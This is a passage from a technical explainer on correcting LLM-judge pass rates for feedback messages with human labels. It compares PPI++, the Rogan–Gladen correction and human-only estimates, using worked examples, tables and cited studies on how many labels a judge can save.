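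Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, with large samples, the tuned weight is never worse than either alternative, because it shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse. It is less safe with small samples, because the same few labels are used to set the weight and calculate the estimate. In an experiment with 20 labels in *No Free Lunch* (2025), ordinary PPI++ intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than they should have. When the weight was estimated on one part of the sample and applied to another, the intervals contained the true value as often as those from human labels alone, but they were wider than the ordinary PPI++ intervals.

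### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner and colleagues prove that the figure of 210 is a ceiling for these data. With a random sample and pass/fail ratings, no unbiased method can make each human label worth more than

1 ÷ (1 − squared correlation)

labels, however many messages the judge rates. For completeness this is 1.40. The same calculation for GPT-4's other criteria gives even less.

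| Criterion | Agreement with the expert | Squared correlation | What 150 labels are worth with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 75% | 0.29 | 210 |
| Selectivity | 71% | 0.21 | 189 |
| Perceptivity | 85% | 0.12 | 171 |

Perceptivity has the highest agreement and the smallest saving. GPT-4 passed 146 of the 150 messages on that criterion, so its verdicts give little information about which messages are good. More generally, Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge with any agreement rate from 50% up to just short of 100% may save no labels, even if its average is unbiased.

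Their best-known result is that if the judge agrees with people no more often than the system's output is good, each human label combined with the judge's scores is worth at most two labels used without the judge. This limit applies, for example, if 95% of a system's messages are good and the judge agrees with teachers on 93%. With the subtraction judge's error rates, each label would then be worth only 1.25. The limit doesn't strictly apply to GPT-4's completeness ratings, because its agreement of 75% is above the pass rate of 55%. The formula with the correlation applies in both cases.

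In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, using a judge's pass/fail verdicts reduced the number of ground-truth labels needed by less than half, except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little. Dorner and colleagues see more scope for savings where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, which may be true of checking whether a feedback message reveals the answer.

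The next table shows how accurate a judge must be for the savings to be large, assuming equal sensitivity and specificity and an unlimited number of judged messages.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Worth of 100 labels if 50% of messages are good | If 90% are good |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 156 | 120 |
| 90% | 278 | 164 |
| 95% | 526 | 253 |
| 99% | about 2,500 | about 970 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction beats using human labels alone only if the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels is above one half, the point at which PPI++ doubles the value of each human label. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must exceed about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half the messages are good. If both are 90%, the correction helps when between 17% and 83% of messages are good. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on chatbot comparisons and found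 none accurate enough for the correction to help, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### Error rates borrowed from another model

So far the labelled messages have come from the same system as the rest. A developer who has validated a judge on one model's feedback may want to reuse the judge's error rates for the next model to avoid paying for more labels. The Rogan–Gladen formula makes this easy, since the only new input it needs is the judge's pass rate on the new messages.

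According to Lee and colleagues, the Rogan–Gladen correction is sound if the judge's pass rate for good messages is the same in the labelled set and the later set, and so is its pass rate for bad messages. The share of good messages may change. Suppose a developer validates the subtraction judge when 80% of messages are good, and only 50% of a later set are good. The judge passes 67.5% of the later set, which Rogan–Gladen corrects to 50%. PPI would subtract the 4 points of leniency measured earlier and report 63.5%, while PPI++ would report 69%. Both methods are wrong here because they assume that the labelled messages are a random sample of the later set, when they came from the earlier one.

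The condition might hold for the same feedback model and prompt in a new term. It is much less likely to hold for a different feedback model, and the estimate can then fail badly, as Fiedler's biology example shows. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models.

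Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's. It passed 69.9% of Gemma's answers, so Qwen's error rates gave

(0.699 + 0.395 − 1) ÷ (0.988 + 0.395 − 1) = 0.094 ÷ 0.383,

or about a quarter. Gemma's true accuracy was 77%. The calculation treated nearly every rejected answer as wrong, when many were right answers that this judge disliked.

| Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | Estimate | 95% interval |
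|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

No method did well with a judge this poor. The raw scores ranked the two models in the wrong order, and correcting them with the borrowed error rates more than doubled the error. PPI++ ranked the models correctly when it used labels from both, with no more labels in total, but it overstated Gemma's lead and its confidence interval did not contain the true difference.

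Checking that the error rates look similar does not make a shared correction reliable either. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the two models' error rates showed no clear difference in the judge's overall accuracy. The models' true scores were only 0.3 points apart, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

This failure is likely with feedback because judges tend to favour their own writing, as o1 did when it scored its own messages and those of teaching assistants. A judge that favours its own messages will usually pass more of the bad ones, so its specificity is lower on them than on other writers' messages. In the first section's example, 80% of system A's messages are good and 75% of system B's, but the judge misses more of B's bad messages, so it passes 84% of A's and 89% of B's. Correcting both scores with A's error rates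 gives 80% for A, which is right, and (0.8875 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ 0.55 = 89% for B. The correction widens B's false lead from 5 points to 9.

A correction can produce an impossible score, which shows that something is wrong. GPT-4 judged that 99% of its own messages met all three of Koutcheme and colleagues' criteria, so it must have passed at least 99% on completeness. Correcting that figure with GPT-4's error rates on GPT-3.5's messages gives 106%. Either GPT-4 judged its own feedback more generously than GPT-3.5's, or its true sensitivity was higher than the 96% measured on 82 messages. The same problem is harder to notice when the corrected score is plausible, such as 89% for system B.

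Fiedler recommends reporting how much the judge's sensitivity plus specificity differs between the models, with an interval. This requires human labels for messages from each model, so borrowing saves much less labeling. Once people have rated messages from the new model, the developer may as well use those labels in PPI++.

### Ordered scores

PPI++ works the same way for average scores. In the invented table of 100 messages scored from 0 to 2 for concealing the answer, the human average was 1.30 and the judge's was 1.52. The covariance between human and judge scores is 0.364 and the variance of the judge's scores is 0.450, so the weight is 0.364 / 0.450 = 0.81. If the judge averaged 1.60 on a very large set of messages, the estimate would be 1.30 + 0.81 × (1.60 − 1.52) = 1.36. The squared correlation between human and judge scores is 0.48, so the 100 human labels give about as much precision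 as 193 would without the judge, and the margin of error falls from 0.15 to 0.11.

A developer who uses a single weight assumes that each extra point from the judge corresponds to the same change in the human score. Chen, Lu and colleagues instead calculate the average human score at each level of the judge's score. In the example, these averages are 0 where the judge gave 0, 0.93 where it gave 1 and 1.68 where it gave 2. The developer then takes a weighted average of these values, based on how often the judge gave each score in the large set. In Chen, Lu and colleagues' simulations, this method gave narrower intervals when the relationship between judge and human scores was far from a straight line.

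The Rogan–Gladen method also works for scales with several levels, but it needs the judge's error rates at every human score level. Lee and colleagues simulated a six-level scale with 200 labelled items. The correction moved the estimates closer to the true distribution but more than tripled the standard errors for the middle levels. Lee and colleagues suggest merging levels that raters seldom use.

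### When to correct and when to collect more

PPI++ is a sensible default when the labelled messages are a random sample of the set the developer wants to describe and the judge has rated many more. If the developer sampled messages based on the judge's verdict, they need to reweight the sample first. A report should give the estimate from human labels alone next to the corrected one, since a large gap between them is a reason to check whether the sample was random. The developer should choose the method before seeing the results, to avoid picking whichever one gives the best pass rate.

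Rogan–Gladen is worth considering when the only human labels come from a set with a different share of good messages and there is good reason to think the judge's error rates are the same on both sets. There is usually no good reason to think this when the two sets come from different feedback models.

Human labels alone are enough when the judge's scores add almost no information. If the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings is 0.1, using the judge would shrink a margin of error of 8 points to 7.6, which hardly justifies the extra assumptions. Human labels alone are also safer when the sample is very small or contains only a few bad messages. If people fail 3 of 150 messages, the judge's specificity is estimated from only those 3, so any correction based on it is unreliable. The Wilson interval for the share of bad messages, 0.7% to 5.7%, uses only the human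 labels.

If the interval is too wide for the decision, the developer needs more human labels. Estimating completeness to within 5 points would take about 270 labels with PPI++ and GPT-4's ratings, or about 380 without the judge. At four minutes a message, using the judge would save an expert about seven hours. Comparing two systems takes more labels, because each system needs its own. With 150 labels per system and a judge like GPT-4 on both, the margin on the difference would be about 9.5 points, which is too large to detect most improvements from one version of a feedback model to the next.
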